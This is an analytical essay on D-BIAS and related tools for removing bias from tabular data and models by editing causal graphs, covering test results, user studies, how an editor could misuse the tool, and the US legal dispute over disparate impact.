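An edit can also change influences that the editor never touched, because the tool rescales only after simulating every column. In the graph with s, a, b and y, suppose a and b originally contributed equally to y, and s, the only parent of b, explained a quarter of the variance of b. After the editor deletes the edge from s to b, the tool computes y from a version of b with only a quarter of its original variance. As a result, a accounts for four fifths of the variance that a and b together supply to y, instead of half.

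In this example, b also becomes pure noise because its only parent no longer affects it. If b is a skill score, a highly skilled applicant may receive a low score, and the simulated outcome will be based on that score. The editor wanted to remove the effect of gender on skill, but the formula also removes everything else that made one applicant more skilled than another.

Other causal methods keep that information. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) preserves each person's position in the distribution of a variable when correcting its value. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) compares this method with one that uses residuals to keep each person's rank within their own group. Under the second method, a woman who outscored 80% of the women would still do so after the correction. Adding each person's residual to Equation 2 would have much the same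 effect for numeric columns, but the corrected data would keep any unfairness in the residual.

### Cutting edges in a data generator

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) cuts edges while generating a new table. The system has a small neural network for each column, which takes the column's parents in the causal graph and random noise as input. During training, another network learns to distinguish generated rows from real ones, and the column networks improve until it can no longer do so reliably. The system then generates the values in each row in causal order.

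The system cuts the edge from gender to job by giving the job network a substitute gender, for instance one drawn at random from the gender column. The generated row keeps its own gender. This is close to what Equation 2 does at α = 0, but the networks can also model nonlinear relationships, and the noise input supplies the variation that the parents don't explain. Because the cut happens after training, one trained generator can produce tables for several definitions of fairness.

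Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) point out in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* that a substitute value can create combinations of parent values that were absent from the network's training data. They applied the same cuts to ten generators of four kinds. The parity gap among real people narrowed for every kind, though for at least two kinds, randomly scrambling the labels would have closed most of the same gap.

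DECAF requires a causal graph, which the user either draws or obtains from a discovery algorithm. The user also names the sensitive attributes and chooses a definition of fairness, which determines the edges to delete. "Fairness through unawareness" removes the direct edge from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. Demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favourable predictions across groups, requires cutting the indirect paths too. Conditional fairness keeps the paths that run through variables the user has declared legitimate. DECAF deletes edges outright and, unlike D-BIAS, has no slider for weakening them. When an edge is deleted, the user can choose a value to substitute for its source variable, for example treating everyone as male when generating the job column.

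Van Breugel and colleagues also raise a problem that applies to D-BIAS. A model trained on corrected data will make predictions about real people, whose data nobody has corrected. Suppose gender affects a skill score with weight 0.5 and the skill score affects the outcome with weight 0.4. If an editor deletes the edge from gender to skill, the corrected table shows no gap in outcome between men and women. But a model trained on that table still learns to add 0.4 for each unit of skill. Real men still score 0.5 higher than women on average, so the model predicts outcomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 higher for them, which is the full indirect effect that the edit removed from the table.

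For example, Ghai and Mueller deleted the edge from gender to marital status but kept the one from marital status to income. A model trained on the edited dataset can still learn that married people earn more. It would then favour men if it were applied to people like those in the original sample, where men were more likely to be married.

DECAF's rule for demographic parity avoids the problem by removing the edge between the outcome and any variable linked to the sensitive attribute in the real data, including the edge from skill to outcome. An editor could make the same cut in D-BIAS, but the model would then not use skill at all, even if the job requires it. Correcting new applicants' data in the same way as the training data would preserve the skill information, and *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* corrects both. The simulation in D-BIAS is badly suited to this because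 it could give a real applicant a random skill score.

### Adding and removing rows

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) treats bias as a fault in a database and repairs it by inserting or deleting rows. The user specifies the sensitive attribute, the outcome, and the admissible variables, through which the attribute may legitimately affect the outcome. The system then looks for a small set of changes that make the outcome independent of all the other variables among people with the same admissible values.

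Suppose department is the only admissible variable, and one department admitted 25 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. Inserting 30 admitted women would bring the women's rate to 40 out of 80, the same 50% as the men's. Deleting 30 rejected women would bring it to 10 out of 20, also 50%. The system would make such a repair in every department without changing the difference between departments. The rows that remain keep their original values, whereas D-BIAS keeps every row and changes some values.

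The user doesn't have to supply a causal graph, so the repair avoids most of the trouble with edge directions that someone editing a graph in D-BIAS faces, but it still depends on a value judgement. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) write in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* that users decide which variables are admissible and which are inadmissible, and that this division expresses social norms. Any variable the user doesn't list counts as inadmissible by default.

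An example from the same paper shows how that default can do damage. A college has two departments that admit people only on their qualifications. Department A admits all of its male applicants and 80% of its female applicants, while department B admits 44% of men and 20% of women. The gaps arise because men and women with the same qualifications choose departments differently. If the user lists both department and qualifications as admissible, the data need no repair. If the user lists only department, the repair will make admission independent of qualifications within each department, even though the admissions process was fair by the paper's own definition.

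Labelling whole columns is also less precise than judging edges. In the Adult data, Ghai and Mueller accepted that working longer hours should raise income but objected to the influence of gender on hours, so they deleted only the edge from gender to hours. Golob and colleagues included weekly hours in all three lists of admissible variables they tried on the same data, so conditional fairness leaves the entire route from gender through hours to income in place. Taking hours off the list would remove this route, but also some or all of the legitimate effect of hours on income.

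*Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the user sort the columns into protected ones such as gender and race, advantaged ones such as income and education, and the rest. The language model that generates the table then reduces every statistical link between the protected and advantaged columns, with a setting that trades fairness against closeness to the original data. At full strength, income becomes independent of gender, both directly and indirectly. The user needs no causal knowledge, but cannot mark an indirect path to income as fair.

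## What the corrections achieved in tests

Ghai and Mueller tested D-BIAS on the invented hiring data, the Adult income data and the COMPAS data. They made the edits themselves, deleting edges they judged unfair, and compared each corrected dataset with a baseline, the original dataset without the sensitive attribute. Each cell below gives the figure for the baseline, then the figure for the corrected dataset. Gaps are in percentage points.

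| Measure | Hiring (gender) | Adult (gender) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 11.1 → 1.7 | 19.3 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 11.1 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 14.3 → 1.4 | 18.0 → 2.3 | 23.1 → 0.7 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 6.8 → 3.6 | 22.5 → 1.9 | 16.9 → 1.6 |
| Nearest neighbours with a different outcome | 19.1% → 12.9% | 17.9% → 4.8% | 33.9% → 2.2% |
| Accuracy | 77% → 77% | 82% → 75% | 67% → 63% |
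| Data distortion | 0% → 6% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 13% |

The parity gap in this table is measured on the recorded outcomes, not on a model's predictions. Removing the gender column doesn't change who got the job, so the baseline figure is the gap in the original data. The error rates and accuracy come from classifiers trained on each dataset.

In the hiring data, deleting the direct edge from gender to job cut the parity gap from 11 points to 6 and distorted the data by 2%. Also deleting the edge from gender to major removed most of the remaining gap but raised the distortion to 6%. Weakening edges can distort the data almost as much as deleting them. When Ghai and Mueller weakened two of the three edges in the Adult data instead of deleting them, the gap was 9 points and the distortion 11%, compared with 6 points and 12% when they deleted them. The tool has to simulate the same columns either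 way, which probably accounts for most of the distortion.

These distortion figures are averages over all columns, including those the tool copies unchanged. If the edits changed only three of the seven COMPAS columns (prior offences, charge degree and reoffending), those three differ from the originals by an average of 0.13 × 7 / 3, or about 30%.

### Why the COMPAS gap hardly moved

Ghai and Mueller deleted the edges from race to prior offences and from race to charge degree, yet the parity gap fell by only one point. They don't explain this result, but they attribute leftover gaps in general to proxies missing from the table, or to linear models too simple to capture how the variables are related.

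Deleting the edge between age and race may also have preserved much of the gap. They had removed it in the refining stage, so the tool copied the age column unchanged, and White defendants were still older on average in the corrected table. If younger defendants reoffend more often, simulated reoffending would still differ by race.

The gaps in error rates shrank far more, but part of that improvement may come from how the tool simulates data. In the corrected COMPAS table, only 2.2% of a person's nearest neighbours have a different outcome, down from 33.9%. Ghai and Mueller count this as a gain in fairness because similar people get similar results. The same drop would occur if the simulation left out the variation that a column's parents don't explain, as the published formula implies it does. Outcomes that follow the other columns this closely are easy to predict, and a model that makes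 almost no errors for either group will have almost no gap in error rates, however large the parity gap is.

This explanation works only if the error rates were scored against the corrected outcomes. Ghai and Mueller scored accuracy against the original outcomes but don't specify which they used for the error rates. The COMPAS figures suggest they used the corrected ones. A model trained on the corrected table should learn most of the 11-point gap between the races in that table's outcomes. But if it got 63% of the original outcomes right, with nearly equal error rates for both races on those outcomes, and a little under half of the defendants reoffended, its predictions would differ between the races by less than 5 points.

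### Whether a seven-point loss of accuracy is small

Ghai and Mueller describe the loss of accuracy as small. In their Adult sample, about 25% of people earned more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. The model trained on corrected data was no more accurate than that. Its F1 score, which gives more weight to finding the rarer class, fell only from 0.69 to 0.63, so it did identify some high earners.

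The unchanged 77% accuracy on the hiring data is not very informative either. About 22% of the invented candidates got the job, so a model that rejected everyone would be about 78% accurate.

Whether lower accuracy is a drawback depends on what the original outcomes record. Hiring data record managers' decisions, so a model that no longer reproduces the managers' prejudice should match those decisions less often. The Adult data record what people earned. Discrimination may have lowered a woman's income, but a lender who needs to know that income is worse off with a less accurate prediction. Reoffending data fall in between, because they depend partly on whom the police arrest.

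We therefore can't use accuracy against the original outcomes to tell lost information from removed bias. A better test would use the outcomes people would have had without discrimination. Real data don't include those outcomes, but the invented hiring data could, because Ghai and Mueller wrote the rules that generated them.

### How automated methods compare

Dropping the sensitive attribute is a weak baseline because its proxies remain in the data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stronger automated methods, eight conventional and eight that use a language model, on the Adult and COMPAS data and a dataset of credit card customers. The table shows some of the results, with the parity gap measured on the models' predictions.

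| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap by sex | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 64.6% | 28.7 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 | 64.3% | 8.0 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 65.3% | 13.7 |
| Average of eight conventional methods | 83.4% | 10.8 | 64.0% | 11.6 |
| Average of eight language-model methods | 78.5% | 15.4 | 59.0% | 38.9 |

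Correlation tuning adjusts the training data to weaken the link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. On COMPAS it removed more than two thirds of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. An automated method can also improve the measure it targets while worsening another. Adversarial training, for example, trains a second model to infer the sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first when the second succeeds. On Adult this nearly closed the parity gap, but the difference between men and women in the share of high earners correctly identified grew from 9.6 points to 21.8.

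These figures are not directly comparable with those for D-BIAS, which measures the parity gap in the outcomes and used only 3,000 of the 48,842 Adult rows. The goals also differ. Conventional methods try to close a gap regardless of how it arose, whereas an editor may deliberately leave the part that runs through a path they consider fair. Still, the results suggest that a large reduction in the gap need not lower accuracy by four to seven points. A direct test would give human editors and conventional methods the same data and score both on the same measures.

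Most of the language-model methods turn each row into a sentence and add 16 labelled examples, chosen or altered to reduce bias, to the prompt. Across the six combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, the conventional methods had parity gaps 48% smaller on average and accuracy 11% higher than the language-model methods. Li and colleagues attribute the better results in earlier studies to test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. The parity gap was more than twice as large on data with the natural proportions as on these balanced sets.

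The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model. GPT-5 and three other models from 2025 also did worse than the conventional methods on the Adult data, though newer models may do better. Fine-tuning a language model on the full training set brought it close to the conventional methods but gave no significant advantage in fairness.

### How users rated D-BIAS

Ghai and Mueller also argue that human involvement has benefits that fairness scores don't measure. To test this, they recruited eight graduate students and two software engineers, aged 24 to 36. Most were computer scientists with no background in algorithmic fairness. Each participant used both D-BIAS and an automated tool on the Adult data, in random order.

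The automated tool was a mock-up based on IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. The user clicked one button to check for bias and another to remove it. After a short artificial delay, the tool displayed the same scores that D-BIAS reaches when the user deletes all the unfair edges, so any difference in the ratings would not come from a difference in the scores.

All ten participants completed five tasks in D-BIAS, such as directing edges, finding proxies and debiasing the data. They then answered 13 questions about the tools on five-point scales. They rated D-BIAS higher on trust, interpretability and accountability, and one said of it, "It feels like I have a say." But they also found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. All these differences in ratings were statistically significant.

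Because both tools displayed identical scores, the study can't show that people remove bias better than software does. It also included no domain experts, although their knowledge is the reason for having a human editor. A hiring manager or a loan officer might choose different directions for the graph's edges than a computer science student would.

The accountability rating measured how responsible participants felt, not whether anyone else could hold them to account. One question was whether the credit or blame for reducing bias belonged to the system or to their own input. People who delete edges by hand will naturally claim more of it than people who press a button. Similarly, the interpretability questions measured whether participants thought they understood how the tool had debiased the data, but didn't test their understanding.

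### Physicians who edit a model directly

Experts did take part in the work on GAM Changer, a tool for editing a trained model instead of its data. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built it for generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate contribution from each variable:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the score into a probability. Each f is a curve that shows how one variable raises or lowers the score. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. The other curves do not change. The tool recalculates accuracy after each edit, can show the effect on a subgroup such as women, and keeps a history of edits.

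One of the models predicted which patients would die of pneumonia, using records of 14,199 people. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because asthmatic patients with pneumonia get earlier and more intensive care, so more of them survive. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions might deny them that care. A physician and the researchers set the contribution of asthma to zero, which gives these patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative correction, since the true risk may be above average.

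Deleting the asthma column and retraining would let related variables take over its effect. Setting the asthma curve to zero avoids this, but leaves in place any part of the effect that another curve already captures.

The pneumonia model also predicted a sharp fall in risk after the age of 100. The team set these patients' risk equal to that of slightly younger patients, so that very old people wouldn't miss out on care. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly classed two survivors among them as likely to die. The tool also showed that a disproportionate share of the affected patients were women, who live longer on average.

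In a second case, a physician edited a model trained on 26,564 child patients to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk. Because missing a case is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, the physician also raised the risk for extremely low blood pressure readings, even though many were probably measurement errors.

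Test accuracy is a poor guide to these edits too, because the hospital records contain the same treatment effects that the physicians wanted to remove. Wang and colleagues consider it less important than how the edited model performs in use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but in 2022 they had no patient outcomes to report. The evidence for the edits is therefore the judgement of physicians on the research team.

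Seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. They volunteered through the online forum of a GAM software library, so they were probably more receptive than most. The ratings measure the tool's usability, not whether the participants' edits made the model fairer.

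Neural networks have no such curves to edit, so *FairLoop* (Möhrlein, Käppel and colleagues, 2025) extracts a decision tree that approximates the network. The user changes the unfair rules in the tree, and the tool fine-tunes the network using the edited tree.

### When ordinary users correct a loan model

An editor could also be someone the model's decisions might affect. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, designed a prototype that let ordinary users change how much each variable counted in loan decisions. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, then tested the idea with a more complex model and more measures of fairness.

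In the first study by Taka and colleagues, 58 people without a background in AI marked loan decisions as fair or unfair and could also change the weights of the variables. The researchers reversed the outcome of each application marked unfair, added the corrected application to the training data and retrained the model. Participants never saw the effect of their feedback. In the second study, 66 people saw the fairness measures update after each piece of feedback and could undo their last change.

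The table shows the results of pooling everyone's feedback into one model. For each attribute, it gives the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. The first study's results use only the applications marked unfair.

| Measure | Study 1: before | Study 1: after | Study 2: before | Study 2: after, marks only | Study 2: after, marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
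| Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

The gains in the first study are so small that retraining on slightly different data might produce them. The second study had larger effects, mostly for the worse. Adding the weight changes lowered all three ratios, and the ratio for age fell by more than a fifth.

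Showing people the fairness measures may not have caused the worse results. The second model had 10,000 training rows instead of 70,000, so each correction had more influence. Participants had only 20 minutes, and many found the task confusing. They also tended to review the same applications, which could add conflicting versions of a single case to the pooled training data.

Not all participants were trying to equalise approval rates. When asked beforehand what fairness meant for loans, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, while 25 chose avoiding disproportionate disadvantage to protected groups. In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership than of any other variable. They cut it by 63% on average, perhaps because they thought owning a car should matter less to a loan decision. Comparing approval rates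 by gender or age wouldn't necessarily show that change as an improvement.

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people without AI expertise to choose among eight fairness measures for a credit model. They didn't retrain the model, so the study shows which measures people want but not what their corrections would achieve. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although it is the measure behind the parity gap. Seven people, the largest group, ranked first a measure that compares approval rates only among applicants who are alike in a relevant respect, such as employment or credit history. Choosing this measure is close to accepting the indirect paths through those variables. The participants then negotiated in three teams, and each team chose this measure together with at least one measure of fairness to individuals.

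*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), another study of credit rating, let 18 participants write their own criteria. They compared outcomes and also specified which variables the model should leave out and how much weight others should have.

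## How an editor's bias enters: leaving unfair edges alone or strengthening them

The people who edited graphs and models in these tests were trying to improve them, at least by their own standards. Ghai and Mueller also consider a prejudiced editor, who can keep the bias already in the data by leaving unfair edges alone. Such an editor can also inject bias that the data did not contain by strengthening or adding unfair edges. Two of the ten participants in their user study worried about biased users.

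### Leaving an unfair edge alone

In the earlier example, gender affects a hiring score directly with weight 0.2 and indirectly through a mediator, along edges with weights 0.5 and 0.4. An editor who deletes only the direct edge leaves an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The corrected dataset would look the same whether the editor never noticed the indirect path, judged it fair, or thought it unfair and kept it anyway.

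The right response depends on why the editor kept the path. An editor who missed it needs a better graph or more training. If the editor judged the path fair, others can dispute that judgement without accusing the editor of misconduct. Knowingly keeping an unfair path is misuse, and Ghai and Mueller note that it makes the whole system ineffective.

An editor can miss an edge that is in the graph. D-BIAS has a slider that hides edges with small weights to make a crowded graph easier to read, but several weak edges can add up to a large gap. D-BIAS also has a "Find Paths" button that lists every directed path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome, so an editor who had used it would find it hard to claim that they overlooked one.

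In the invented hiring data, a partial correction can look reasonable. Deleting only the edge from gender to job raised the share of women who got the job from 15% to 19% and lowered the share of men from 26% to 25%. The remaining 6-point gap came mostly through the choice of major.

In Ghai and Mueller's story, Jane, a data scientist, makes this edit and then also deletes the edge from gender to major. She recognises that her company isn't directly responsible for how few women study computer science, but she doesn't want a model to learn that pattern. Another data scientist could have stopped at 6 points and given the company's lack of responsibility as the reason, and nobody could tell from the data whether that reason was sincere.

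### Reasons to correct only part of a gap

The best reason to leave an edge alone is that the path through it is fair. If the job requires a computer science degree, an employer can defend the path through college major.

An editor may also want to limit the loss of accuracy or the distortion of the data. Ghai and Mueller suggest partial correction for such cases. In their trial on the Adult data, they deleted the edge from gender to marital status but weakened the edge from gender to work class by only 25% and the one to weekly hours by 75%. This left a gap of 9 points instead of 6 and reduced distortion by only one point. They don't give the accuracy of a model trained on the partly corrected data, which might have been a better argument for partial correction.

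An editor who weakens an edge to remove bias could also inject some. Because Equation 2 leaves out some variation, weakening the edge by as little as 25% may tie the simulated column more closely to gender than the original column was.

### The edge from gender to marital status

Most men in the Adult sample were married and most women were single, which Ghai and Mueller attributed to sampling bias. They wrote that gender and marital status would ideally be unrelated, and deleted the edge between them. Deleting it probably had a large effect, since the partial correction cut the gap from 19 points to 9 and deleted only this edge, weakening the others.

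Their diagnosis is plausible, since the population can't contain far more married men than married women, but it doesn't determine what an editor should do. They gave the same diagnosis for the link between age and race in the COMPAS data, but removed that edge in the refining stage, which left the data unchanged. Here they waited until the debiasing stage, so the tool generated new marital statuses and incomes. Two editors who agree about the cause of a pattern could therefore produce different datasets.

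Someone could also question the diagnosis, because the sample is mostly employed people, and in 1994 married women were less likely than married men to have a paid job. On this reading, the pattern partly reflects how couples divided work and childcare, and an editor might consider it a real social inequality or a matter of private choice.

Employers may also have paid married men more because they saw them as breadwinners. The unfairness would then lie in how marital status affects pay, and the edge from gender to marital status would be the wrong one to delete.

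An editor could hold any of these readings in good faith. Anyone who calls an edge "unfair" or an omission "misuse" has already assumed an answer to questions like these, so a disputed edit is weak evidence that the editor is prejudiced.

### Strengthening an edge

Strengthening an unfair edge is easier to recognise than leaving one alone. To demonstrate misuse, Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the edges from gender to marital status and from marital status to income. The share of women earning more than $50,000 fell from 12% to 1%, while the share of men rose from 31% to 38%, so the gap widened from 19 points to 37. Among the 895 women in the sample, the number of high earners fell from roughly 107 to 9. In the hiring data, doubling the edges from gender to job and from gender to major widened the gap from 11 points to 27.

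The edges in the Adult demonstration lie on the same path, so their effects multiply. In a linear model, doubling both edges on an indirect path quadruples the path's effect. In the running example, the indirect effect would grow from 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the total effect of gender from 0.4 to 1.0, before the tool rescales the columns.

Only one of the doubled edges starts at gender. Doubling the edge from marital status to income strengthens every path that includes it, whichever attribute the path starts from. Ghai and Mueller's graph also has an edge from race to marital status, so their edit probably strengthened an effect of race on income too. Someone checking for discrimination might still think the edge from marital status to income looks harmless.

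The variance example from the discussion of Equation 2 shows what doubling a single edge does to a correlation. There y has a variance of 1, with 0.1 from the sensitive parent and 0.9 from another parent, and a correlation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32 with the sensitive parent. At α = 2 the covariance doubles. The weight on the random draw is 1 − α = −1, so the formula also adds noise, and the variance of y becomes

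0.9 + 0.1 × (2² + (−1)²) = 1.4.

The new correlation is 2 × √0.1 / √1.4 ≈ 0.53.

The noise can also defeat the edit. If the sensitive attribute is the only parent of y and explains all its variance, the correlation starts at 1. At α = 2 it becomes

2 / √(2² + (−1)²) = 2/√5 ≈ 0.89.

Here the slider marked as strengthening weakens the link. This happens only when the parent explains nearly all of the variance. If it explained only a tenth, the original correlation would be 0.32, but the published formula would still produce 0.89 because it omits the other nine tenths.

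These formulas don't apply exactly to the Adult demonstration, because income there is a category. The tool gives each person the most likely label, which tends to exaggerate differences between groups. Part of the increase from 19 points to 37 may therefore come from the simulation rather than the doubled edges. Ghai and Mueller don't report a comparison that would separate the two effects, such as a table simulated with the sliders barely moved.

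An editor can also increase bias without strengthening any edge. Ghai and Mueller mention weakening or deleting other relevant edges, which makes the sensitive attribute matter more by comparison. In the variance example, weakening the other parent by 50% reduces its contribution from 0.9 to 0.45. The variance of y falls to 0.55, and its correlation with the sensitive parent rises from 0.32 to 0.43. Deleting the other parent's edge would leave the correlation at 0.32, because the random draws would restore the lost variance.

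Deleting an edge widens a gap when the deleted path favours the disadvantaged group. Suppose the direct edge from gender gives men an advantage of 0.2, but women have more education, which reduces that advantage to 0.1. An editor who deletes the edge from gender to education doubles the men's advantage from 0.1 to 0.2, though the deletion would look like an ordinary correction to an observer.

Inventing a bias with no basis in the data is harder, because an added edge between unrelated variables gets a weight close to zero, and the slider can at most double it.

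Computer security researchers study deliberate tampering with training data, which they call data poisoning, including changes meant to make a model less fair. They usually worry about an outsider who adds false records, but an editor in D-BIAS is already allowed to change the data and can do so with a slider.

### Using the slider for policy

The slider has legitimate uses beyond correcting bias. Suppose Jane's company wants much more experienced candidates. Ghai and Mueller propose that she strengthen the edge from work experience to job, so that any model trained on the new table will favour experience. They also suggest strengthening the edge from education to income to reward people with more education.

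A policy of giving experience more weight may widen a gap that nobody meant to change. Suppose each unit of experience adds 0.3 to a hiring score, and men average half a unit more experience because more women have taken career breaks. Experience then contributes 0.15 to the gap between men's and women's scores, and doubling its weight raises this to 0.30. This wouldn't happen in the invented hiring data, because no path runs from gender to experience. Age does affect experience there, so younger candidates would lose out.

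The education edit resembles the diploma requirement that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. A company that strengthens education's influence in its training data might likewise have to show why the job needs that much education.

Ghai and Mueller point out that Jane could instead build the policy into a custom algorithm. That would take more work, but colleagues could see the rule and challenge it. Editing the dataset makes it falsely appear that the company has always valued experience that highly. Someone who later trains a model on the table may mistake the policy for a pattern in past decisions.

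### Overcorrection

An editor can also remove too much. If the mediator in the running example is a skill the job needs, the unfair effect of gender is 0.2. Deleting both paths removes 0.4, which erases a difference the editor should have kept.

A correction can even reverse a gap. In the Berkeley data, deleting only the edge from gender to department would give roughly the weighted rates that Freedman and colleagues calculated, turning a 14-point gap favouring men into a 4-point gap favouring women. The edit was a mistake if applicants chose their departments freely. If the university steered women away from the less crowded departments, the edit was justified but incomplete, because under Ghai and Mueller's rule the direct effect favouring women is also unfair.

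The D-BIAS slider stops at α = 0, so it can't turn an edge that favours men into one that favours women. But an editor can still shift the overall effect in women's favour by deleting paths that favour men and strengthening those that favour women.

Even a well-judged correction gives some people worse outcomes, because the tool tries to keep the total number of favourable outcomes unchanged. After the full correction of the Adult data, the share of women with high incomes rose from 12% to 21%, and the share of men fell from 31% to about 27%. Critics of group-conscious measures object to this kind of trade-off.

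### Whether group-conscious edits are themselves discrimination

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, sex and some other characteristics. Since *Griggs*, courts have also recognised disparate-impact liability under the act. Even an employer that doesn't mean to discriminate can be liable for a practice that excludes more of one group, unless the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

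The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) criticizes how federal guidelines apply this rule. The office, part of the Justice Department, wrote the opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will watch group results and adjust their decisions to balance them. In its view, anyone who loses a job or promotion through such an adjustment has suffered discrimination, even if the method looks neutral. The opinion quotes a Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution guarantees "equal laws, not equal results".

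The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had scored higher, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. The ruling was narrower than the argument that relies on it. The city lost because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable, so an employer with such evidence might still be allowed to discard results.

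Defenders of disparate-impact law say it does not require equal results. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. If it does not, removing it takes away nothing that anyone had earned. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, adds that the law can expose intentional discrimination that an employer has disguised.

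Of Jane's edits, the two sides would disagree mainly about deleting the edge from gender to major. Both should accept that a model must not learn from managers who preferred men, so they should have little objection to the aim of deleting the edge from gender to job. But Jane's company didn't cause the difference in majors, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to prove that the employer's own practice caused a disparity. Choosing to delete the edge from gender to major because doing so closes a gap is close to the balancing that the Office condemns in its opinion.

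A defender of disparate-impact law would ask whether the job requires the major. If it does, the company can keep the path. Otherwise Jane could delete the edge from major to job, so that major no longer counts for anyone. That edit treats men and women alike, but it might not satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, which considers a neutral change discriminatory if its motive is to alter the balance between groups.

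Jane could also reply that *Ricci* concerned people who had already taken an exam, whereas she makes her edits before a model has judged any applicant. This seems a good reason to distinguish the cases, since she isn't taking away a result that anyone has earned. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks only motive matters.

US law is unsettled, and federal agencies have moved towards the critics. The EEOC (2026) voted on 29 June to rescind 1979 guidelines that had protected employers who considered race or sex in decisions meant to improve opportunities for minorities and women. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. The EEOC has since also proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate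 Impact Guidance*.

But these agencies can't change the statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the legal opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end disparate-impact claims by private parties or under state law. The law firm Littler notes that two older Supreme Court decisions, which allow some voluntary affirmative action plans in limited circumstances, also still stand. The 14 attorneys general say they will keep enforcing disparate-impact rules in their states.

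The dispute has also reached laws written for AI. Colorado passed a law that required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination but exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case, arguing that both the duty and the exemption violated equal protection. The department wrote in its complaint that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July.

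An employer can now face legal risk whether it corrects a gap or leaves it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintended bias. An editor who leaves an edge they consider unfair may therefore be following a lawyer's advice, and an employer that stops testing may never learn the edge exists.

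### What the displayed fairness measures would reveal

D-BIAS shows five fairness measures after each edit, and an observer might try to detect misuse from them. The table applies the most direct measure, the gap in outcomes, to edits discussed above. Gaps are in percentage points, except in the example with weights, which uses units of the hiring score.

| Edit | Gap before | Gap after | How the change looks |
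|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: no edits | 19 | 19 | No improvement |
| Hiring: delete only gender → job | 11 | 6 | Improvement |
| Adult: double two edges | 19 | 37 | Clearly worse |
| Running example: delete the direct edge, strengthen gender → mediator by 50% | 0.4 | 0.3 | Improvement |
| Berkeley: delete only gender → department | 14 | 4 | Improvement |

Crude strengthening is immediately visible in the gap. So is a disparity left in place by an editor who made no changes, though the gap doesn't show whether they had a good reason. A mixture of edits is much harder to catch. In the running example, the direct effect of 0.2 disappears while the indirect effect grows from 0.2 to 0.3, so the total falls even though the editor has made one unfair path stronger. A prejudiced editor who understood the display could remove a conspicuous direct edge and strengthen a less obvious indirect path.

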